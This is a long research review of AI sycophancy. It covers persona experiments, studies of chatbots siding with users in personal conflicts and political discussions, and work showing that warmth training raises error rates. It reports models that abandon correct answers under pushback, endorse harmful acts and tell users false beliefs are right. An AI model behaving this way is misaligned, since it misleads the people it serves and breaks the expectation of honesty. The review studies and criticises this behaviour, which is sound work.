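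### Four sets of instructions

The *objective* persona had instructions to aim for accuracy rather than agreement, point out errors and weak reasoning even when the user hadn't asked, and keep its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The *hard-sycophantic* persona had instructions to agree even when in doubt, never contradict the user, and back down if the user objected. The *soft-sycophantic* persona led with agreement but could raise concerns gently. The *baseline* persona had no instructions, so it behaved as the model does by default.

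The four personas had about the same knowledge, unlike the two travel agents, which differed in basic competence. All four scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test in which the questioner expresses no opinion. They differed in how they used that knowledge when a user expressed an opinion.

The personas differed most when the user kept arguing. Naveed and Fain used 3,160 items from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had a simulated user argue repeatedly against the model's answer. The objective persona still had the right answer at the end on 82% of the items, and the hard-sycophantic persona on 9%. The hard-sycophantic persona had changed its answer on 86% of the items within the first two turns. Merely questioning a correct answer had much less effect. The objective persona then switched to a wrong answer 4% of the time, and the hard-sycophantic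 persona 15%.

Another test used 1,591 personal conflicts, with one description from each side. In 63% of the conflicts, the hard-sycophantic persona told both sides they were not in the wrong, compared with 19% for the objective persona.

The baseline persona was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions with two possible answers, its answer matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. A model that ignored that view would match it about half the time.

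### What the users thought

Naveed and Fain randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the four personas. Each person discussed three proposals with their persona: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges. After each discussion, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the model had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied with the conversation.

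The paper gives average ratings for only some of the personas, so the table also shows how much higher each persona was rated than the objective one. These differences are adjusted for the topic and for how participants felt about it beforehand. Dashes mark figures the paper does not report.

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy under pressure (TruthfulQA) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
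| Told both sides they were not in the wrong | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Respect, average | 3.66 | – | – | 4.47 |
| Respect, lead over objective | 0 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction, average | 3.76 | 4.41 | – | – |
| Satisfaction, lead over objective | 0 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Trust, average | 3.73 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Trust, lead over objective | 0 | 0.52 | – | – |

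The objective persona was the most reliable under pressure, but participants rated it clearly lower than the other three on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the baseline on trust.

Accuracy under pressure fell by 51 percentage points from the baseline to the hard-sycophantic persona, but the respect rating rose by only about 0.03 and satisfaction fell by about 0.12, and neither difference was statistically detectable. From the objective persona to the baseline, accuracy fell by only 22 points, but respect rose by 0.78.

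The user ratings look more like the row for validation, which comes from a separate test of how often each persona affirmed the user. Validation rises steeply from the objective persona to the baseline and then levels off. Four personas are too few to show that validation caused the ratings, but users can at least see validation in a single conversation.

Disliking disagreement and failing to notice sycophancy are different failings, and saying that people like sycophancy conflates them. If people dislike disagreement, their ratings still carry information about behavior, but a low rating may be a sign of honesty. Ratings carry no information about sycophancy if people fail to notice it.

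### Disagreement or bluntness

The objective persona's low ratings may have had little to do with disagreement. It was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, get to the point quickly and stop once it had made its point, while both sycophantic personas were instructed to be warm. A participant who was told briskly that their argument had a gap may have minded the criticism or the brisk tone. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their study can't separate the two.

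Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, did vary them separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots adopted the participant's opinion and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one was full of praise and the other had a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
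|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more genuine and the flattering one less so. The neutral chatbot that kept presenting both sides is the closest match to Naveed and Fain's objective persona, and it did poorly. But presenting both sides did not hurt the chatbot that did so warmly, so a warmer objective persona might have closed some of the gap. It might not have closed all of it, because Sun and Wang also found that participants felt more irritated and critical, on average, when the chatbot didn't come to agree with them.

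These effects were small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated how complimentary the chatbots were at 4.97 for the flattering ones and 4.81 for the neutral ones. The study is more useful as an example of how to separate agreement from tone than as an estimate of how much each matters.

### Whether there was anything to notice

With about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a small difference between the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona. Judging by the precision of its other comparisons, it would often have missed a true difference of less than about a third of a point, but it was unlikely to miss one as large as the 0.78-point difference between the objective persona and the baseline.

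A much larger experiment suggests that the true difference is small. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, collected about 10,000 chats from 1,510 people who were making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some chats were with a chatbot that behaved much like ordinary products, and others were with one given an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable.

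People responded slightly unfavorably to the extra sycophancy, but their ratings barely reflected its effect on their decisions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind.

In Naveed and Fain's study, participants also never saw the failures that the tests had measured. Whether a four-day week should be standard has no agreed answer, so the hard-sycophantic persona had no correct answer to abandon. Someone told they are right in a personal conflict can't tell that the assistant would have said the same to the other person. Both sycophantic personas also agreed with users less often on political statements than on the other two sets of opinion questions. Since the proposals were political too, the hard-sycophantic persona may have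 differed less from the baseline in these discussions than it did in the tests.

Sycophancy also had little measurable effect on what participants thought or wrote. They changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever persona they talked to. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and 4% of those with the baseline, but the evidence that the personas differed overall on this measure weakened once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

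In a second study, 198 other people each drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the personas. Another model, which was not told which persona had given the feedback, graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average. Their final quality did not differ detectably between personas, and any difference from the baseline is unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, so their first drafts may have needed little fixing.

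Preferring an agreeable persona doesn't seem to have hurt people much in these tasks. Finding out whether users notice sycophancy requires a task in which it does them some harm.

### When sycophancy spoils the work

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed the students' mistaken ideas, while the other corrected them. The two behaved similarly when a student's question contained no mistake. Students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and that of a repaired one with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one.

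The students' ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ detectably. With 24 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the interviews were consistent with this result. When the researchers asked students to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 mentioned nothing resembling sycophancy, and 12 of those 17 had noticed no difference.

The students did, however, think that their program had improved more with the correcting chatbot and that this chatbot had helped them consider more alternatives. Some attributed the difference to themselves. One believed they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. This is better evidence that users failed to notice the chatbot's conduct than the similar ratings in Naveed and Fain's study, because here the conduct affected the work the students were doing.

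### Noticing and minding

People can recognize sycophancy when someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between another person and a chatbot told either to flatter and agree or to challenge. In two samples of nearly 300 people each, readers rated the flattering chatbot as more sycophantic by 2.3 and 1.6 standard deviations, both very large differences. These readers had an easier task than the students, since the flattery was aimed at somebody else and the questionnaire told them what to look for.

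Yet readers who saw more sycophancy trusted the chatbot only slightly less (r = −.08 in one sample and −.11 in the other). Rehani and colleagues divide sycophancy into three parts. Readers who saw more flattery and eagerness to please trusted the chatbot less (−.26 and −.34), while those who saw more enthusiasm trusted it more (.24 and .25). Uncritical agreement, the part closest to what the accuracy tests measure, had almost no relation to trust (−.01 and .02).

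The similar ratings of the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona have several possible explanations. Participants may not have noticed a difference, or they may have noticed the extra agreement and not minded it. The flattery may also have put some of them off while the enthusiasm won others over. Naveed and Fain's questionnaire also asked whether the model had considered several perspectives fairly and had encouraged participants to consider views other than their own. Low marks on those questions alongside high trust would suggest that people noticed and didn't mind, but the paper doesn't report results for those questions.

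### Getting from approval to shared values

None of these ratings measures whether users think the model shares their values. Even the question about respect doesn't, because people can treat a viewpoint respectfully while rejecting it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if all three had been equally appealing. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, a judgment that resembles the value understanding Hegemann and colleagues measure. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say theirs gave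 the most objective advice.

Sycophancy can therefore make people feel understood, and most participants here preferred it even when a neutral chatbot was available. This seems to conflict with the finding that extra sycophancy earned no better ratings. The difference may come from the method, since Naveed and Fain's participants each used only one persona and had no other to compare it with. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used both kinds of chatbot, but they discussed decisions set by the researchers.

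Whether the objective persona deserved its low ratings also depends on what its users valued, which Naveed and Fain didn't measure. They cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they want from AI. If the study's participants shared that priority, the persona that best served their values got the worst ratings. But someone who wanted a sympathetic partner for thinking aloud would have been right to prefer the baseline.

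One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would first ask people how much they want to be corrected, then have them work through factual questions, including some they had already answered wrongly. Each person would get one of four assistants, either warm or blunt, that either corrected mistakes or gave in. People would rate their assistant on the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, so the ratings would be judgments about values. If people dislike disagreement, they should rate the warm assistant that corrects them below the warm one that gives in. If they only dislike bluntness, they should rate both warm assistants about equally and both blunt ones lower.

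Participants would then learn that their assistant had given in to somebody who argued for the opposite answer, and would rate it again. If the ratings fell, people had probably not noticed this behavior before, and if they stayed the same, people probably didn't mind it. With ratings as variable as those in Naveed and Fain's study, the experiment would need roughly 600 people per assistant to reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a point.

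## Agreement taken for objectivity: personal conflicts and political conversations

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually want an outside opinion, and an assistant that sides with everyone can't give them one. They also have something to lose in a quarrel, such as a friendship, unlike with the policy questions in the four-persona study. So they have good reason to rate an assistant lower if they notice that it always agrees with them.

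### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts by people who asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong in a conflict and were judged to be, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the Reddit posts, the models had to answer only whether the poster was in the wrong. For the other two sets, GPT-4o judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

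The 49% is a difference in percentage points, so the models' endorsement rate was more than 49% higher than the human rate. According to counts in the paper's 2025 preprint, among replies that took a clear position on a request for advice, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time and people did so 39% of the time. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure for those posts is 0% only because of how the researchers chose them. The models endorsed the potentially harmful acts 47% of the time.

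The percentages for advice requests and harmful acts exclude replies that took no clear position. Those replies made up more than half of every model's responses to advice requests. When they are included, two of the models explicitly endorsed users only about as often as people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply to it. The reply either took the author's side, as GPT-4o originally had, or made the forum's case against the author in the same style. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded like a machine or a close friend, and the second varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it.

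In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the assistant was instructed to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were instructed to be polite and empathic, so bluntness is less likely to explain low ratings here than it was for the objective persona. Neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

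The table shows how much agreement changed people's answers, in points on scales that run up to 7. For the imagined conflicts, the figures are for plainly worded replies that participants believed came from an AI.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
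| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The agreeing assistant made people less willing to apologize, make amends or change something about themselves, yet they rated it higher on every measure. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants whose assistant had agreed with them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose assistant had disapproved. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may be part of the reason.

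Trust in the AI's morals comes closest to a judgment about values, since people rated whether the AI had integrity and was moral, truthful and considerate. But the experiments had no neutral assistant, so they can't show how much of each gap came from liking agreement and how much from disliking condemnation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

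Moral trust also depended on who people thought had written the advice. In the second experiment, believing that a person had written the reply raised moral trust by 1.09 points, even though the text was identical. This effect was larger than that of reversing the verdict. People had less moral trust in the adviser when the reply was labeled as an AI's, but the reply changed their view of the conflict just as much.

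### Two verdicts, equally objective

Participants often described the agreeing assistant, in their own words, as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups in how often people mentioned objectivity. According to Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

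The live chats support a slightly different conclusion, because neither assistant was objective. Each one's verdict was set before the user typed anything. The researchers had also asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, so the condemning assistant was not necessarily more accurate. Participants who found the two equally objective correctly judged them to be equal but overestimated how objective they were.

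They missed that the verdict didn't depend on their story. This is hard to see from one conversation, because each person heard only one verdict, with reasons fitted to their own story.

The wording of the replies makes this even harder. In an example from Stanford's account, a user had pretended to be unemployed for two years to their girlfriend. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply reads like analysis because it contains no flattery and no statement that the user was right.

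In the second experiment, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement raised their sense of being in the right and lowered their willingness to make amends. A reputation for objectivity may make agreement more persuasive. But the researchers only measured how objective people thought the adviser was and didn't vary it experimentally, so people who were already sure of themselves may have found agreement both more objective and more convincing.

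### Political conversations

People seem much less willing to call a chatbot objective when it disagrees with them about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots. Most of the chatbots had instructions either to validate people's opinions or to challenge them. People viewed the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

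Participants were right to judge the chatbots that argued against their views as biased, but the validating chatbots were just as one-sided. A fixed political slant can't explain why participants judged the two kinds differently, because both kinds' positions depended on the user's opinion, and the researchers had recruited fairly balanced numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Judgments of bias seem to have depended on whether the chatbot agreed with the participant.

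*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary version of GPT-4o, or talked to it about cats and dogs for comparison. The second repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones had the opposite effect.

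A chatbot can take someone's side by praising their view, supplying facts that support it, or both. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some agreeing chatbots presented facts supporting the user's view and others only validated the user, while disagreeing chatbots either presented opposing facts or only disagreed. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation was mainly responsible for how much they enjoyed the conversation. Someone on guard against flattery may therefore be watching for the wrong thing, because a selection of accurate facts can mislead without any praise.

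It is unclear why people in these experiments called disagreement biased while Cheng and colleagues' participants did not. People often have firm views on abortion or gun control, whereas the live chats were about conflicts in which both sides had reasonable arguments. The measures also differed. Cheng and colleagues counted words that people volunteered, and people who would call a response biased if asked may not say so unprompted.

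Ordinary commercial chatbots also adapt to users' politics. *AI Pandering* describes an audit in which language models played users with various political views and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology. The chatbots still moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they stated the same facts with different degrees of confidence to different users.

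### Values reflected back

Chatbots can mirror users' values as well as their opinions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had Claude models identify the values expressed in about 308,000 conversations with Claude that called for some judgment, all from one week in February 2025. They counted a value as mirrored if both the user and Claude expressed it, as when both stressed authenticity. Among conversations in which users expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude supported the user's values, 15.3% of those where it acknowledged them but suggested another perspective, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them.

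Users learn little about an assistant when it stresses a value they have already mentioned. Suppose an assistant firmly committed to authenticity would stress it to 90% of the users who mention it, and an assistant that merely follows its users' lead would do the same. By the calculation used earlier for a yes answer, hearing the assistant stress authenticity multiplies the odds that it is firmly committed by 90/90, or 1. The odds don't change, so the reply is better evidence of what the user cares about than of the assistant's commitment.

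A value the model expresses is stronger evidence about the model when the user did not introduce it, and strongest when the user wanted the opposite. Claude tended to respond with honesty and ethical integrity to users who valued deception, most of whom were trying to get harmful or explicit content from it. But Claude strongly resisted users in only 3% of conversations, so most users seldom see this kind of evidence.

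Mirroring isn't always flattery. Authenticity came up most often when users wanted help with marketing, fiction or their careers, and a cover letter should sound like the person sending it. Huang and colleagues leave open how much of the mirroring was appropriate rather than sycophantic. Their method also doesn't record who expressed a value first. Some matches must be coincidences, since Claude expressed the value of clarity in about one conversation in six.

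### Too agreeable to believe

Some users are skeptical of a chatbot that agrees with them. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the flattering chatbot seemed less authentic when it adopted the user's opinion, and their statistical model linked this loss of authenticity to lower trust. Of the roughly 56 people who talked to the chatbot that praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed skepticism about it in written comments. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

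Agreement in a neutral tone was more convincing. One man who received it thought the chatbot agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming, although it had been instructed to agree with him. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply sounded like a machine but hardly at all when it sounded like a close friend, though the estimate of this difference is imprecise.

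Friendly agreement had mixed effects on trust. Sun and Wang also found that agreement irritated people less than balanced responses did, which they estimate raised trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.25 points. Praise raised trust too, by making the chatbot seem more like a person. But the chatbot also seemed less authentic, which lowered trust, and the separate estimates don't show which effect was larger overall.

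Sun and Wang's participants could also see their chatbot change. It opened with a balanced overview of self-driving cars, then argued only for the user's side once the user had given an opinion. Cheng and colleagues' participants did not have this clue, because the assistant in the live chats took the user's side from the start.

Users who don't know a subject may miss even clear signs of sycophancy. In a study by Bo and colleagues, students repaired faulty programs with two chatbots, one that corrected their mistakes and one that affirmed them. Most students did not notice that the second chatbot was affirming their mistakes, and they relied on both about equally. Before and after each task, they rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. They started with about as many misconceptions in the tasks with each chatbot. On average, the correcting chatbot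 made them less confident in their mistaken beliefs, while the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on that confidence.

One student told the correcting chatbot that a program was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training examples that don't hold for new data). The chatbot correctly replied that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and afterwards rated the chatbot's reliability as low, still believing that it had been mistaken. A developer who saw only the rating would have counted this correction as a fault.

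Many of these students had noticed sycophancy in chatbots they used in daily life, and some treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that an answer might be wrong. This habit is sensible, but it doesn't help them detect agreement that sounds like analysis. Another student pointed out that wrong answers are easy to recognize only in a field one knows well.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is a fault only if the user is wrong, and a good assistant will often agree with a user who knows the subject. Suppose a user is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Half of all assistants answer independently and are right 80% of the time, while the other half always agree with the user. An independent assistant agrees with this user 74% of the time, because both are right on 72% of the questions and both are wrong on 2%. Seeing an assistant agree on one question therefore lowers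 the probability that it is independent from 50% to about 43%.

A single disagreement proves that the assistant is independent, even though the user is right in 69% of disagreements. A user who thinks less of an assistant for contradicting them may therefore be right about the question and still misjudge the assistant. Their judgment would be reasonable if some assistants were biased against the user, as the challenging chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments were.

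Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens to a reasonable person who doesn't know that an AI chooses its examples to fit what they have just said. Suppose the person assigns each hypothesis h a probability p(h). They tell the chatbot one hypothesis, picked at random according to those probabilities, and it replies with an example d that fits. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of any hypothesis h is

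p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. This sum is also the probability that the chatbot offers d, because its choice depends only on which hypothesis the person picks. When we average the new probability over every example the chatbot might offer, the two therefore cancel, leaving p(h). On average, people's beliefs stay where they were. But each person who keeps receiving examples that fit the same hypothesis grows surer of it, whether or not it is true.

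Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. The sequence 8, 10, 12 follows the rule, but someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two learns nothing from it because it fits that guess too. After two more sequences, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers had found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses and 5.9% of those who saw sequences from GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about choosing them. People did best when the sequences did not depend on their guesses, so an assistant that always contradicts its user is a poor substitute for one that responds independently of the user's views.

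Questions of value are more complicated, because an assistant that acts on its user's values is supposed to rank them as the user does. A person who puts loyalty before candor may be well served by an assistant that approves of a white lie told to protect a friend. But the agreeing assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live chats approved of what people had done regardless of their values. It would have told someone who cared deeply about fairness that they were justified in treating a friend unfairly.

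A user could check whether an assistant shares their values or just sides with them by starting a new conversation and describing the conflict as the other person would. If the assistant was applying the user's values when it took their side, it should now find the person telling the story in the wrong, provided it knows those values, but if it sides with whoever is typing, it will approve again. One such check isn't conclusive, because models' moral judgments are fragile. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* cites research in which changing the pronouns or tone of a Reddit dilemma was enough to reverse a model's advice.

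## Warmth, human-like manner, fluent prose and prior expectations

People can think better of an assistant because it sounds kinder, writes more confidently or has a more impressive name, even when it behaves no differently. This matters more than random error in their judgments would, because a more appealing manner sometimes comes with worse behavior, and people can then rate the worse assistant higher.

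### Warmth and similarity

Experiments on human-like manner usually measure trust or liking. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also asked a question closer to shared values: "How similar to you was the AI?" Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 short interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers used instructions to set the chatbot's warmth and competence, each at one of three levels. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two interactions, and then the researchers changed the instructions.

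The table shows how much the average ratings changed between the lowest and highest levels.

| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the user | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Human-like | +1.31 | no significant effect |
| Useful | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Frustrating | −0.74 | −2.16 |

Trust depended mostly on competence, while perceived similarity depended at least as much on warmth as on competence. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and competence on either rating, so we can roughly add their effects. Users would then trust a warm but incompetent chatbot about 1.7 points less than a cold but competent one, but rate it about 0.3 points more similar to themselves. The 0.3-point difference is too small to be sure of, but trust is clearly a poor substitute for perceived similarity here. A study that measured only trust would have made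 warmth look fairly unimportant.

The other 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. They rated chatbots instructed to share the user's feelings as 0.34 points more similar to themselves, but this instruction had no detectable effect on trust. Instructions to take the user's perspective raised ratings of both similarity and trust.

Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth made the chatbot less frustrating on average, and that the effect of warmth on how human it seemed did not depend significantly on competence. These results give little support to the claim in their discussion that friendliness without competence backfired, making the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating. Most of the benefit came between the lowest and middle levels of warmth, so the study may be better evidence that people dislike coldness than that they like warmth.

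"Similar to you" could also mean talking like you rather than sharing your values. Participants gave low similarity ratings overall, but the ratings varied greatly by topic. In the group that saw different levels of warmth and competence, they averaged 3.07 for relationships and healthy living and 2.25 for biology and history. People may feel more similar to a chatbot when they talk about their own lives, whatever its values are.

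The model, the topic and the maximum reply length stayed the same for each participant. But Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the warm replies were as accurate as the cold ones, so we can't tell whether the higher ratings were mistaken.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how warmth affects a model's answers. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer that it has good intentions. By this definition, a warm manner is a cue about values as well as a pleasant style.

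The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. To check that the training had worked, they measured how much more likely a text was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" than phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

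The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. On average, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often:

| Test | Increase in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and tells them they are right.

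Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the training process itself probably didn't cause the gap. Instructing models to be warm, as Kadambi and colleagues did, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

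Most of the warm models kept their general knowledge, so many of their new errors probably came from giving accuracy less weight than comfort. These errors are therefore more relevant to values than ordinary mistakes. A user who values truth over comfort has less in common with the warm model than with the original, even if the warm one seems much kinder.

But Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask people how much they trusted the models or felt that the models shared their values. The claim that warmth can improve those judgments while behavior gets worse depends on combining their results with those of Kadambi and colleagues, who used a different model and method. Newer models have also replaced the five that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. Their result does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such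 as skilled therapists' replies.

A simple model shows why it matters whether warmth and good behavior go together. Suppose that users rate assistants by both behavior (B) and manner (M), and give manner twice the weight:

rating = B + 2M

Let B and M vary equally across assistants, with correlation ρ. The correlation between ratings and behavior is then

(1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ)

If manner and behavior are unrelated (ρ = 0), users' ratings still track behavior loosely, with a correlation of 0.45. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.76 because manner is a useful clue to behavior. At −0.5 it is zero, and below that users tend to prefer assistants that behave worse. The extent to which judging by manner misleads users therefore depends on how developers build assistants as well as on the users.

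### Seeming human

Warmth is only one of the cues that can make an assistant seem human, and the others don't always accompany it. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 invented requests to say who was in the wrong in an everyday conflict. GPT-4.1 Mini had the warmest and most human-like style but used words such as "I" and "we" in only 12% of its replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose style was the least warm, used such words in 84%.

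Gemini also gave explicit verdicts most often, in 65% of its replies. The other three models more often discussed the conflict without saying who was wrong. No model refused or replied that an AI could not make such a judgment. So the warmest model was not the one that gave verdicts most often, although Ayad and Mitra did not assess the quality of the verdicts.

A human appearance can also affect people's reported trust in an agent more than their reliance on its advice. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants reported more trust in agents that looked more human, but how far they relied on an agent's advice depended mainly on its quality. Researchers who measured only reported trust would have missed this and concluded that appearance had misled people.

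This kind of evidence is rare. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of trust in human-like agents, and most of them used still images or hypothetical scenarios and asked people how much they trusted the agent. Making an agent more human-like does not always increase trust, since some people find an almost-human face or voice eerie. Many of the studies found that eeriness lowered trust, but others found no effect.

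### Confident, long and polished answers

Most users can't check every claim an assistant makes, so they may take a confident tone as a sign that it knows the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found early evidence of this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make models answer assertively or cautiously, and had crowdworkers mark the errors. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

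The hired raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though the researchers counted fewer. The researchers note that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the content had changed along with the tone.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions, then explain each answer at three lengths and with three degrees of certainty. The answer stayed the same across its explanations, and 179 people estimated the probability that it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers had expected people to find the multiple-choice questions hard to answer without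 help, so that they would have little besides the explanation to judge by.

Polished prose seems to have less consistent effects than length or certainty. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. They tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement. But they disagreed about which were more trustworthy, with some clearly favoring the human originals and others the improved versions.

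In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers could not reliably tell how much a language model had contributed to research summaries. They associated engaging and concise writing with human authors, but their trust did not vary significantly with who they thought had written a summary. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found no evidence that the style of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Good writing can apparently make a text more appealing without making readers trust it more.

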